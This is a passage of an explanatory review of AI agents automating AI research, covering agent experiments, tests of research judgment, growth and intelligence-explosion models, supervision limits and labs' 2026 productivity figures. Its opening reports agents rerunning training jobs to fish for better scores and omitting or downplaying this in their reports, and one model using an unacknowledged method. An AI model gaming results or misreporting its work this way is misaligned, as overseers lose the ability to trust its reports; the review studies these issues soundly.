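Both models made their results look better than they were. They reran nearly identical training jobs so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol did not mention them at all. In the alignment experiment, an automatic monitor caught most such behavior, but here people had to check each submission. If agents' reports need that much scrutiny, handing them the research saves less human time than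 it appears to.

Newer models came out before Epoch finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method derived from a partial version of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original even though both already had the idea, so lacking the idea was not the only obstacle.

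SDPO is a demanding standard because Epoch chose a method that had succeeded, and nobody knows how many human teams tried to beat the same baseline and failed. A competent researcher with 3,000 processor-hours might well have reached 15% or less. The agents could not match a good human invention on demand, but the result doesn't show that they are worse than typical researchers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have lowered its result.

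### Tests of judgment alone

The Kirgis experiment suggests that agents choose badly among research directions, but it doesn't separate that choice from the rest of the work in a project. Other tests isolate the choice. In TASTE, which Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, a model reads two proposals for safety research and picks the better one. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score 60% or more about one time in 25, and this was the best of several models, so the result is weak evidence that the model has any skill. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

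Anthropic got a more hopeful result. Its researchers reviewed records of sessions from early 2026 in which colleagues had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. They picked 129 moments when the person had gone in a wrong direction, which they later corrected. They gave various Claude models the session up to that moment and had each propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could read how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the person's was better. It preferred the model's step in 51% of comparisons for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% for Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

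The 64% figure does not show that the model has better research taste than Anthropic's staff, because the comparison used only moments at which the staff had gone wrong. Suppose a person and a model are equally good, and each independently takes a wrong turn at one moment in five. Among the moments at which the person went wrong, the model will have chosen well at 80%. On these assumptions, an equally skilled model should win far more than half of the comparisons, and 64% would be a poor result.

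Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison. As a check, it gave the same kind of judge another 127 moments at which the person's next move had been strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of these, which shows at least that the judge was not simply favouring answers from Claude.

The two figures also allow a rough estimate. If a share f of all decisions were wrong turns and the rest were strong moves, the model would win

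0.64f + 0.20(1 − f)

of them, which passes one half only when f is above 68%. Researchers would have to be going wrong more than two thirds of the time before the model's choices were better on the whole. The estimate leaves out all the ordinary moments between the two extremes, and the 20% is for several models together, so it is only a guide.

The rise from 51% to 64% is still subject to one bias, because the judge knew how the person's choice had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's. A sensible-sounding suggestion that was never tried has an advantage over one known to have wasted time. This bias applies equally to both models, and they faced the same moments, so the improvement between them is better evidence than either figure alone. That improvement is hard to reconcile with the TASTE rerun, but the tasks are different. Choosing the next step in debugging a crash depends on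 evidence already on the screen, while a research proposal has to be judged on results that do not exist yet.

### Model age, task type or a score

| Test | Data | Problems | Checks | Learning algorithm | Choice of results | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Human text; a starting program | People, per task | Evaluator that people wrote | People designed the search | Program, by score | People |
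| Autoresearch, 2026 | Human text; a training script | People, once | One fixed measure | Agent edited the small model's training code | By score | People |
| A-Evolve-Training, 2026 | Human text; a data pipeline from people, which agents altered | People: the contest | Development puzzles and the public leaderboard | Agents, starting from a human recipe | Agents, under fixed rules | People |
| Alignment researchers, August 2026 | Human text and published papers; mostly the small models' own outputs | People: ten failures | Benchmarks that people selected | Agents, mostly adapting published methods | By score | People |
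| Two unpublished papers, 2026 | Human text; data that agents found or made | People: one question each | AI reviewers during the work, the authors afterwards | Agents | Agents | People |
| Epoch's SDPO test, 2026 | Human text; existing code | People: beat a baseline | Measured performance, then people reading the reports | Agents had to invent it | Agents | People |

People set the problem and the purpose in every row. The agents did well in the first four tests and badly in the last two. The age of the models does not explain the difference, because Opus 4.8 was used for both the successful alignment experiment and the two rejected papers in the same summer.

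Newer models do perform better on tasks that can be scored. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the same piece of training code. Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In a pilot by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, people worked on a similar problem with a randomly assigned model (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. METR (2026) separately found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. There is no such series of results for open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat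 their test with Opus 5 and Fable 5, which would be a better guide to open-ended research than extrapolating from tasks that are easy to score.

The presence of a score explains more, as Chen and colleagues' ranking of checks would suggest. It can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch's agents had a score too. They lacked a way to reach a high score through small changes to familiar methods. Such a way existed in the alignment experiment, where nearly every method was a variation on published work, and in A-Evolve-Training, where the gains came from training settings and the mix of data. Prime Intellect, a company that has run agents in its own scored contest, also found that newer models were much better than older ones at choosing and interpreting experiments, but that none produced a fundamentally new method, even when they couldn't copy from the internet.

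The results most likely mean that agents can now take over a research task when it has a reliable score and recombining known ideas is enough to raise that score. Two other differences between the tests make this less certain. The successful agents were compared with easier human work, such as untested ideas, while the unsuccessful ones were compared with finished papers that had taken months. The successes were also reported mostly by people who had built the systems, and the failures by outsiders. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders see only the research that the leading laboratories publish, so the laboratories may have better or worse results that they haven't released.

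Researchers also disagree about how much of AI development consists of tasks that agents can already do. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a loop could make a lot of progress on scored tasks alone, with people choosing how to score them. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

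None of these tests measured how much human help would have turned a failure into a success. AI reviewers rejected the agent's drafts in ten successive rounds, and each time it revised the same paper instead of changing course. A few minutes of Nguyen's time on the second day therefore might not have been enough to stop the agent from concluding that its detector was impossible. It may have needed someone who could order it to start again. A rerun in which the authors could step in for a fixed number of minutes would show how many hours of human help it takes to make these papers worth publishing, and whether newer models need fewer.

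## Human researchers as the bottleneck in models of automated AI development

An hour of expert help might have been enough to get the two rejected papers accepted, or forty hours might not have been. How much such help affects the pace of AI development depends on how much work machines can finish between human decisions, and on whether extra machine work can make up for a decision that nobody has time to make. Economists and forecasters have modeled both factors. In these models, the transient and structural positions become claims about numbers, such as the share of research tasks that only people can do and how fast that share shrinks.

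### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation helps less and less, because the other parts take as long as before. If each activity i takes a share fᵢ of the total time and becomes sᵢ times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …)

times as fast. The table applies this to a research project. Its shares and speedups are hypothetical and serve only as an illustration.

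| Activity | Share of researcher's time | Speedup from AI | Time afterwards, as a share of the old total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to do | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Designing experiments | 15% | 2 | 7.5% |
| Building them | 35% | 20 | 1.75% |
| Running them | 15% | 20 | 0.75% |
| Analyzing results | 20% | 5 | 4% |
| Communicating | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| Whole project | 100% | about 3.4 | 29% |

Half of the work is now 20 times as fast, but the project as a whole is only about 3.4 times as fast. Deciding and communicating used to take 15% of the researcher's time and now take more than half. Making building instantaneous would raise the overall speedup only to 3.7, while doubling the speed of deciding would raise it to 4.2. If machines did everything except deciding, and did it instantly, projects would run only ten times as fast.

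Amdahl's law suits a computer program, whose steps are fixed, but research is more flexible. If experiments are cheap, a team can try all ten of its ideas instead of spending a week choosing the best one, which replaces human judgment with machine work. Cheap experiments can also increase the need for human judgment, because somebody has to interpret the extra results. A model therefore needs a number for how well machine labor can substitute for human labor.

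### Why the elasticity matters more than the human share

Economists call that number the elasticity of substitution, σ. If machine labor becomes 1% cheaper relative to human labor, a company that wants the most research for its money will use about σ% more machine labor relative to human labor. The standard formula with a constant elasticity is

Y = (aHʳ + (1 − a)Mʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, H is human labor and M is machine labor, all equal to 1 at the start, and a is the weight on human labor, here set to 0.1. If σ is below 1, then r is negative, so as machine labor grows without limit, Mʳ approaches zero and output approaches a ceiling of 0.1^(1/r) times H.

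| Elasticity σ | Ceiling if people keep to their old tasks | Ceiling if people move to the tasks machines can't do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |
| 1 or more | None | None |

The last column comes from a model by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. When machines take over nine tenths of the tasks, the people who used to do them can help with the remaining tenth, which then gets ten times as much human labor. With L researchers and a share α of tasks that AI can do, the ceiling is

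L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

When the human share is 10%, this ceiling approaches 10 times L as σ approaches zero, which matches the limit given by Amdahl's law. Amdahl's law also assumes that researchers freed by automation can do the remaining human work, since a researcher who finishes one project sooner can start the next. This is optimistic, because someone who was good at building experiments may not be good at choosing them.

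In the table, the elasticity affects the ceiling more than the human share does. In the middle column, cutting the human weight from 10% to 1% at an elasticity of 0.2 raises the ceiling only from 1.8 to 3.2. Keeping the weight at 10% and raising the elasticity to 0.8 lifts it to 10,000. A forecaster who knows only that people still do a tenth of the work therefore knows very little about how much they limit the rest of it.

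The formula also shows that human labor can be necessary without limiting the pace of research, though people often confuse the two claims. When σ is below 1, human labor is necessary, as the structural position holds, because output falls to zero if H does. A fixed H also limits output, however many machines are added. When σ is exactly 1, research still produces nothing without people, but a fixed number of people can reach any level of output with enough machines. When σ is above 1, machines can continue the research without people.

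A high ceiling on output can also be too far away to matter. If the elasticity of substitution between human and machine labor is 0.8, reaching even half of the 10,000-fold ceiling would take about five million times the starting machine labor. A thousandfold increase in machine labor raises output about 220-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase raises output 9.9-fold, so close to the 10-fold ceiling that further machines add almost nothing.

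### How many agents one person can supervise

Human research bandwidth, the amount of choosing, steering and checking that the available researchers can do in a given time, can be worked out more directly. If an agent needs 20 minutes of a person's attention every 4 hours, one person can supervise

240 minutes / 20 minutes = 12 agents

and do nothing else. In practice the number is lower, because several agents will sometimes need help at once and have to wait.

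Better agents work longer without help, but a longer piece of work may also take longer to check. The next table shows what happens when agents can work for 40 hours at a stretch.

| How checking time changes | Attention per check | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 20 minutes | 120 |
| Grows with the square root of the work | 63 minutes | 38 |
| Grows in proportion to the work | 200 minutes | 12 |
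| Grows twice as fast as the work | 400 minutes | 6 |

If checking time grows in proportion to autonomy, a tenfold gain in autonomy saves no human time. Running the agents on faster chips doesn't help. An agent that does 4 hours' work in 2 needs its 20-minute check twice as often, so one person can supervise only six agents and gets the same amount of finished work. Output per human hour rises only if each check covers more work or takes less time.

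The cases in earlier sections fall in different rows. A proof checker verified the 17-million-line proof that Alpöge found with Claude, so human checking time hardly depended on the proof's length. In Epoch AI's test, people had to review each submission because they couldn't rely on the agents' reports.

A company with too few researchers to supervise all its AI agents can also choose to check less of their work. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers, each able to supervise 12 agents, and enough chips to run 120,000. It can leave nine tenths of the chips idle or let most of the agents run unsupervised. One professor interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies to "try to remove the humans, by all means" once people became the bottleneck. Whether people limit the pace of AI development therefore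 depends partly on how much unchecked work a company will accept.

### When growth runs away

The models so far hold the machines' ability fixed. In an improvement loop, research improves the machines, which then do more research. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether this loop could produce runaway progress through software alone, with no additional chips. They started with the case where AI can do all the research.

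The usual starting point is an equation for how fast the level of technology A improves:

rate of change of A = δ Rᵝ′ A^(1−β), with β′ written as λ below

In this equation R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated work, and β, which is positive, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, and g becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ/β is above 1, which means that each doubling of total research effort to date more than doubles software quality.

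If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, each doubling of the software takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into just under four years. This is what "runaway" means in these models, although physical limits would stop any real system before it got that far.

Suppose that research needs some human work that machines cannot replace, which caps R at ten times what people could do alone. Once R reaches that cap, R^λ stops growing while A^(−β) keeps falling, so progress slows instead of exploding. With the same β, each doubling takes about 1.7 times as long as the last. If the cap is k times the human level, the time needed to reach any given level of technology falls by a factor of at most k^λ. With k at 10 and λ at 1, progress that would take people alone a century still takes at least ten years.

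### A human share that shrinks but never disappears

The structural position gives this result only if the human requirement really stays fixed. In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that only people can do never reaches zero, but it shrinks as the technology improves:

1 − α = A^(−μ)

The usual models treat research effort as a single pool, which implies that enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the research that each unit of compute can produce on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of tasks it can do at all. If efficiency rises as A^η, an explosion requires both

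λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

Progress accelerates indefinitely if AI becomes both more efficient and more capable, even though people still do some of the work at every stage. Efficiency alone is not enough because the growing number of machines is eventually held up by the work left to people, and with capability alone, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli expressed each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1 and estimated both ratios from recent AI progress. The capability ratio was 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and the efficiency ratio was 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that sampled from these uncertain estimates. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, so on these estimates the shrinking human share is probably not what would stop the loop. But with an efficiency ratio of 1.07, growth would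 accelerate slowly at first. In the model's long run, each doubling of cumulative research, after allowing for duplication, would raise the growth rate by only about 5%.

The estimate for capability relies on a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, which METR measures mostly on software problems. It assumes that the trend extends to tasks such as choosing research directions, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt. If the human share stopped shrinking above zero, the ceiling would return, though it might still be very high. At the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, a permanent human share of 10% would allow research capacity to grow about 370-fold, and a share of 1% would allow more than 100,000-fold. Supporters of the structural position therefore have to argue for a low elasticity as well as a permanent human role if they want to show that people will keep AI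 development slow.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead how strong the loop is now. They add up every route by which a 1% improvement in algorithms affects the pace of further improvement:

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Suppose a 1% improvement in AI algorithms directly raises the pace of further improvement by 0.4%. It also raises the capability of AI systems by 0.5%, and each 1% gain in capability raises the pace by 0.8%. The total effect on the pace is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8%. Because this is below 1%, the algorithms' percentage growth rate falls over time unless people or chips are added. The total would pass 1% if each 1% gain in capability raised the pace by more than 1.2%. A shortage of human judgment reduces the effect of capability on the pace, because more capable agents speed research up less if they spend their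 time waiting for decisions.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, but Cunningham and colleagues say it has been rising. They also point out that I. J. Good was wrong to treat an intelligence explosion as certain once machines could design better machines, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines improve.

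### Compute as the rival bottleneck

An idea for a better training method is of little use until someone tests it, and a large test can occupy thousands of chips for days. If research labor and this "experiment compute" are poor substitutes for each other, replacing every researcher with an AI that works without rest would mostly leave more experiments waiting for chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure whether compute can substitute for research labor. It fitted the constant-elasticity formula to data on research compute and labor at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline version, the two were substitutes, with an elasticity above 1. In a second version, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models and the resulting expense of each full-scale experiment,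 they were complements.

The choice between these versions depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If tests on small models reliably predict results in large ones, extra labor can be useful even with little compute. One of the five AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) warned that some techniques work only at scale. For instance, training on human ratings might not improve GPT-2 even though it works well on GPT-4.

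The interviewers asked these researchers to imagine that a company replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute for experiments kept growing only at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that this 900-fold increase in labor would make AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. If labor and compute have equal weight in the constant-elasticity formula, those guesses correspond to elasticities of about 0.5 and 0.93. The researchers agreed that compute would limit the speedup, but their lowest and highest guesses differed by a factor of ten.

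They also described ways to get more out of the same chips. Tireless researchers could catch subtle bugs before a run starts, watch every experiment and stop the hopeless ones early. Eth and Davidson likewise conclude that workarounds might keep a runaway loop going despite costly experiments and training runs that last months. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment and training compute, so his 49% assumes that neither limits progress.

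Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews, and data in 5. One scientist at a leading AI company called human time a "massive binding constraint" and said it would disappear once models could evaluate their own answers well enough. Fifteen of the researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test also failed to do.

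### A forecast in which people drop out

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a three-stage model that combines several of these bottlenecks into a forecast. The group is best known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own development that year.

1. AI takes over coding. The stage ends with an "automated coder" that can replace a company's whole coding staff.
2. AI catches up in research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", whose taste matches that of the best human researcher and which makes all the human ones unnecessary.
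3. AI improves itself without people, until it approaches the limits of intelligence or runs short of compute.

The model therefore assumes the transient position, in which people matter until the end of the second stage and not afterwards. Only the timing is uncertain. After the first stage, better coding helps less and less because experiments have to wait for chips. Better research taste still helps because it gets more out of each experiment. The fastest simulated takeoffs involve a "taste-only singularity", in which taste improves quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The group says that many of the model's settings are intuitive guesses.

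The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed a good deal during 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) switched to a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers, and their dates moved only slightly earlier.

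The forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) changed sharply on November 10, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4%. They all now expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

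| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

These methods agree fairly well, but several use evidence from the same company, so they could all be wrong together. The February date becomes later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May. The forecasters have also erred in both directions, which is a reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. They then underestimated the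 speedup of 2026 and have no firm explanation for the error.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that even a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves.

1. AI capabilities grow through better algorithms and through more training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to make up the whole difference. For example, if they used to supply half of the growth, they must now improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
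2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiment compute. If the two have equal weight and an elasticity of 1, output rises with the square root of labor, so labor has to become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes still more, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12 times, though such self-reports may be too high. Under Amdahl's law, researchers could become 12 times as productive only if at most a twelfth of their original work, about 8%, got no speedup. Deciding and communicating took 15% in the illustration at the start of this section, so AI would have to be speeding up at least one of them as well.

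Cotra's second step depends on the elasticity being 1. If it were 0.5, with equal weights, even unlimited labor could only double the rate at which algorithms improve, so a threefold increase would require better use of the chips. METR's estimate, if right, is therefore evidence against the view that compute already severely limits researchers. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after another tenfold increase in labor.

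### Jumps, losses and weak loops

Forecasts like these assume that AI research labor adds up much as human labor does, but Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, which Tadepalli cites, limits which improvements an AI system can find. Possible improvements are like apples hanging at different heights, and the system can pick only those below a certain height. Suppose a training program has 100 possible improvements left and current agents can find 30 of them. In the first week, the agents do as much as a large team of engineers. After that, they find almost nothing, even if the company runs many more of them, so the company would gain more by spending its next dollar on human researchers.

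Each new generation of AI can make harder improvements, bringing another jump in progress, and each human discovery may open up new easy ones. Human hours per improvement would then fall after every release and rise again before the next. Short tests on code that only people had worked on would also overstate how well agents would perform over a year. Tadepalli objects that the model treats AI labor as abundant and so leaves out limits on computing power, which are the tighter constraint by his own estimates. If new systems arrive often enough, agents may also never run out of improvements they can make.

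In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that runaway improvement needs a closed loop that produces bigger gains each time round and never loses efficiency to friction. He expects such losses to accumulate and progress to look more linear than exponential, though he accepts that models will become central to building their successors. He says agents can lower one measure of error, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He expects adding agents and compute to bring more repetition. By his account, more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, which developers have to gain without damaging the model elsewhere.

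The growth models already account for these losses. Repetition makes λ smaller and mounting difficulty makes β larger, so the disagreement is about how large the losses are. Such losses don't stop a loop whose returns stay above the threshold. Anthropic's alignment agents did raise several benchmark scores at once, but apparently with some loss in instruction following, which is the kind of damage Lambert describes. The acceleration METR estimated is harder to reconcile with his expectation of linear progress, unless it turns out to be one of the jumps in the apple-picking model.

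The technology writer Ramez Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. He argues that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. His estimate is more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, whose 9% return would need to be only about 1.7 times as large. This wide gap suggests that no one can yet say much about the loop's strength from public data.

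After the AI Futures Project's November update, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objected that forecasts rely on inferred task lengths far longer than those OpenAI and Google report from their own work. He considers the reply that Anthropic may be far ahead of both. Outsiders can't settle this because METR's report withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Naam criticises Anthropic for insisting on this. The two sides are also measuring different things. An agent that can be trusted alone only with short tasks may still speed up a researcher who gives it dozens a day, although that researcher remains part of the loop.

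### What would bind after people

If people stopped being the bottleneck, compute for experiments would probably be the next one. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes improvements to software, to chip technology and to chip production. Better software can run immediately on existing chips, but a better chip design has to be manufactured, and making more chips may require more factories. Work on robots, proteins or fusion reactors would also have to wait for data from the physical world. One researcher in Forethought's interviews thought that machine labor might then be best used to build laboratories that produce results faster.

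Coordination among AI researchers is a less familiar limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, written for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) points out that most growth models allow arbitrarily fast progress if enough researchers work at once. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test one change before they can plan the next. Some steps in AI experiments must also wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers would also need plans that don't overlap and a way to learn from one another's results. If they share the same biases, extra copies add less. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

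Trammell proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research labor or the technology for dividing it up and recombining it, such as software for running teams of agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of machine researchers, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly than the supply of machine researchers but faster than technology in general, the explosion still comes but takes longer. If it only supports steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

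Even with perfect coordination, each trip around the loop takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite at a definite date unless this generation time rapidly approaches zero. Suppose the first new generation takes six months to build and each later one takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many generations would then fit into one year. If a person also had to spend one day approving each generation, there could be at most 365 a year. One person working full time could approve them all, and progress could still be faster than exponential because each generation might be a bigger improvement than the one before.

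## What laboratories measured in 2026

Growth models of automated research depend on how much of the work people still do and how much AI speeds it up. These figures are mostly known only to the companies that build the leading AI models. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. Its report, *When AI Builds AI*, found that almost all the public evidence came from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released more evidence, and Anthropic let METR examine some of its internal records.

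In a July note, METR (2026) distinguished what AI contributes to research, such as code, from the resulting gain in capabilities, which appears only later, in a finished model. Neither measures human hours per unit of improvement, which should fall toward zero if the transient position is right. A company can write more code and build better models just by hiring more people.

### Anthropic: more code, and people to read it

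Anthropic published its figures on engineers' productivity with AI in June 2026. Tom's Hardware pointed out that they were self-reported and unaudited, and that they came days after the company had filed to go public. Productivity gains would appeal to investors. Anthropic also used the figures to argue that the world should have the option of pausing AI development, and rapid acceleration supports that argument too.

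As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. Anthropic counts only lines that reach production, and its leaders put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. The count is probably low, since it omits some of Claude's lines, and people didn't write all of the remaining code, which includes automatically generated files.

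This share measures activity. It could reach 100% while engineers still worked full days deciding what the code should do and reading the result.

Code per engineer is a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, after four years in which the amount had barely changed. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is for work that people would never have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes replaced little human work.

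Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what an eightfold increase in a researcher's code implies about their total output (METR, 2026). If coding used to take half of the researcher's time, and every project needed code and other work in a fixed ratio, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would then fill the day. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that researchers can partly substitute code for other work.

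- If code is a poor substitute for other work, with an elasticity of 0.5, coding must have become about 23 times as fast. The researcher now spends about a sixth of the day on it and gets 2.75 times as much done overall.
- If code is a good substitute, with an elasticity of 3, coding need only be 4.2 times as fast, because the researcher now codes almost all day. The same formula then gives an overall gain of about 3.

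The result is close to 3 either way, well short of 8. Kwa presents the assumptions and conclusion as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree. The calculation also assumes that researchers wrote the extra code because it was worth having, but some of it may have been worth very little.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

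Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a credible measurement of this gain could settle disagreements about forecasts. It also quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one observed, or about fortyfold if the fourfold figure is taken at face value. By October, as the previous section described, METR thought progress had doubled, while staff put their own gain at only about 12-fold. Anthropic's estimate was probably too high, unless much of the doubling came from something other than AI.

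The finding most relevant to human limits is not quantified. Human code review became a new bottleneck at Anthropic as more code moved through the company, which Anthropic calls a sign of Amdahl's law. A review bottleneck follows from the supervision arithmetic in the previous section if checking time grows with the amount of work. Employees also had more new ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

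Anthropic has started to automate the checking as well. A separate Claude reviews each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it goes into the codebase. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer can add to human checking. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the bugs that engineers catch the reviewer would miss, and that figure is needed to judge whether it could replace human checking.

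The rate at which staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude also fell steadily for a year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly completed the work without needing corrections. The success rate comes closer to measuring human input than any count of code, because a person has to spend time only at the beginning and end of a successful session. But a Claude model graded the sessions, and the mix of tasks changed from month to month.

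### OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI was judging its own progress toward a public target, and it also sells the agents. It repeated one of the paper's figures in a commercial post about the work customers could hand over to them.

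As of mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the people's working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* gives the ratio as 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, and notes that it includes parallel agents and the subagents they start. An agent that spends eight hours on an approach that fails still adds a full workday to the total. The human total includes managers and infrastructure staff, since OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher.

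The ratio measures activity, but it also gives a rough idea of how close people are to the limit of what they can supervise. If each agent needed 20 minutes of attention every 4 hours, as in the previous section's example, 24.8 agent-hours would take about two hours of a person's day. Use varied widely around the average, however. By mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 worth.

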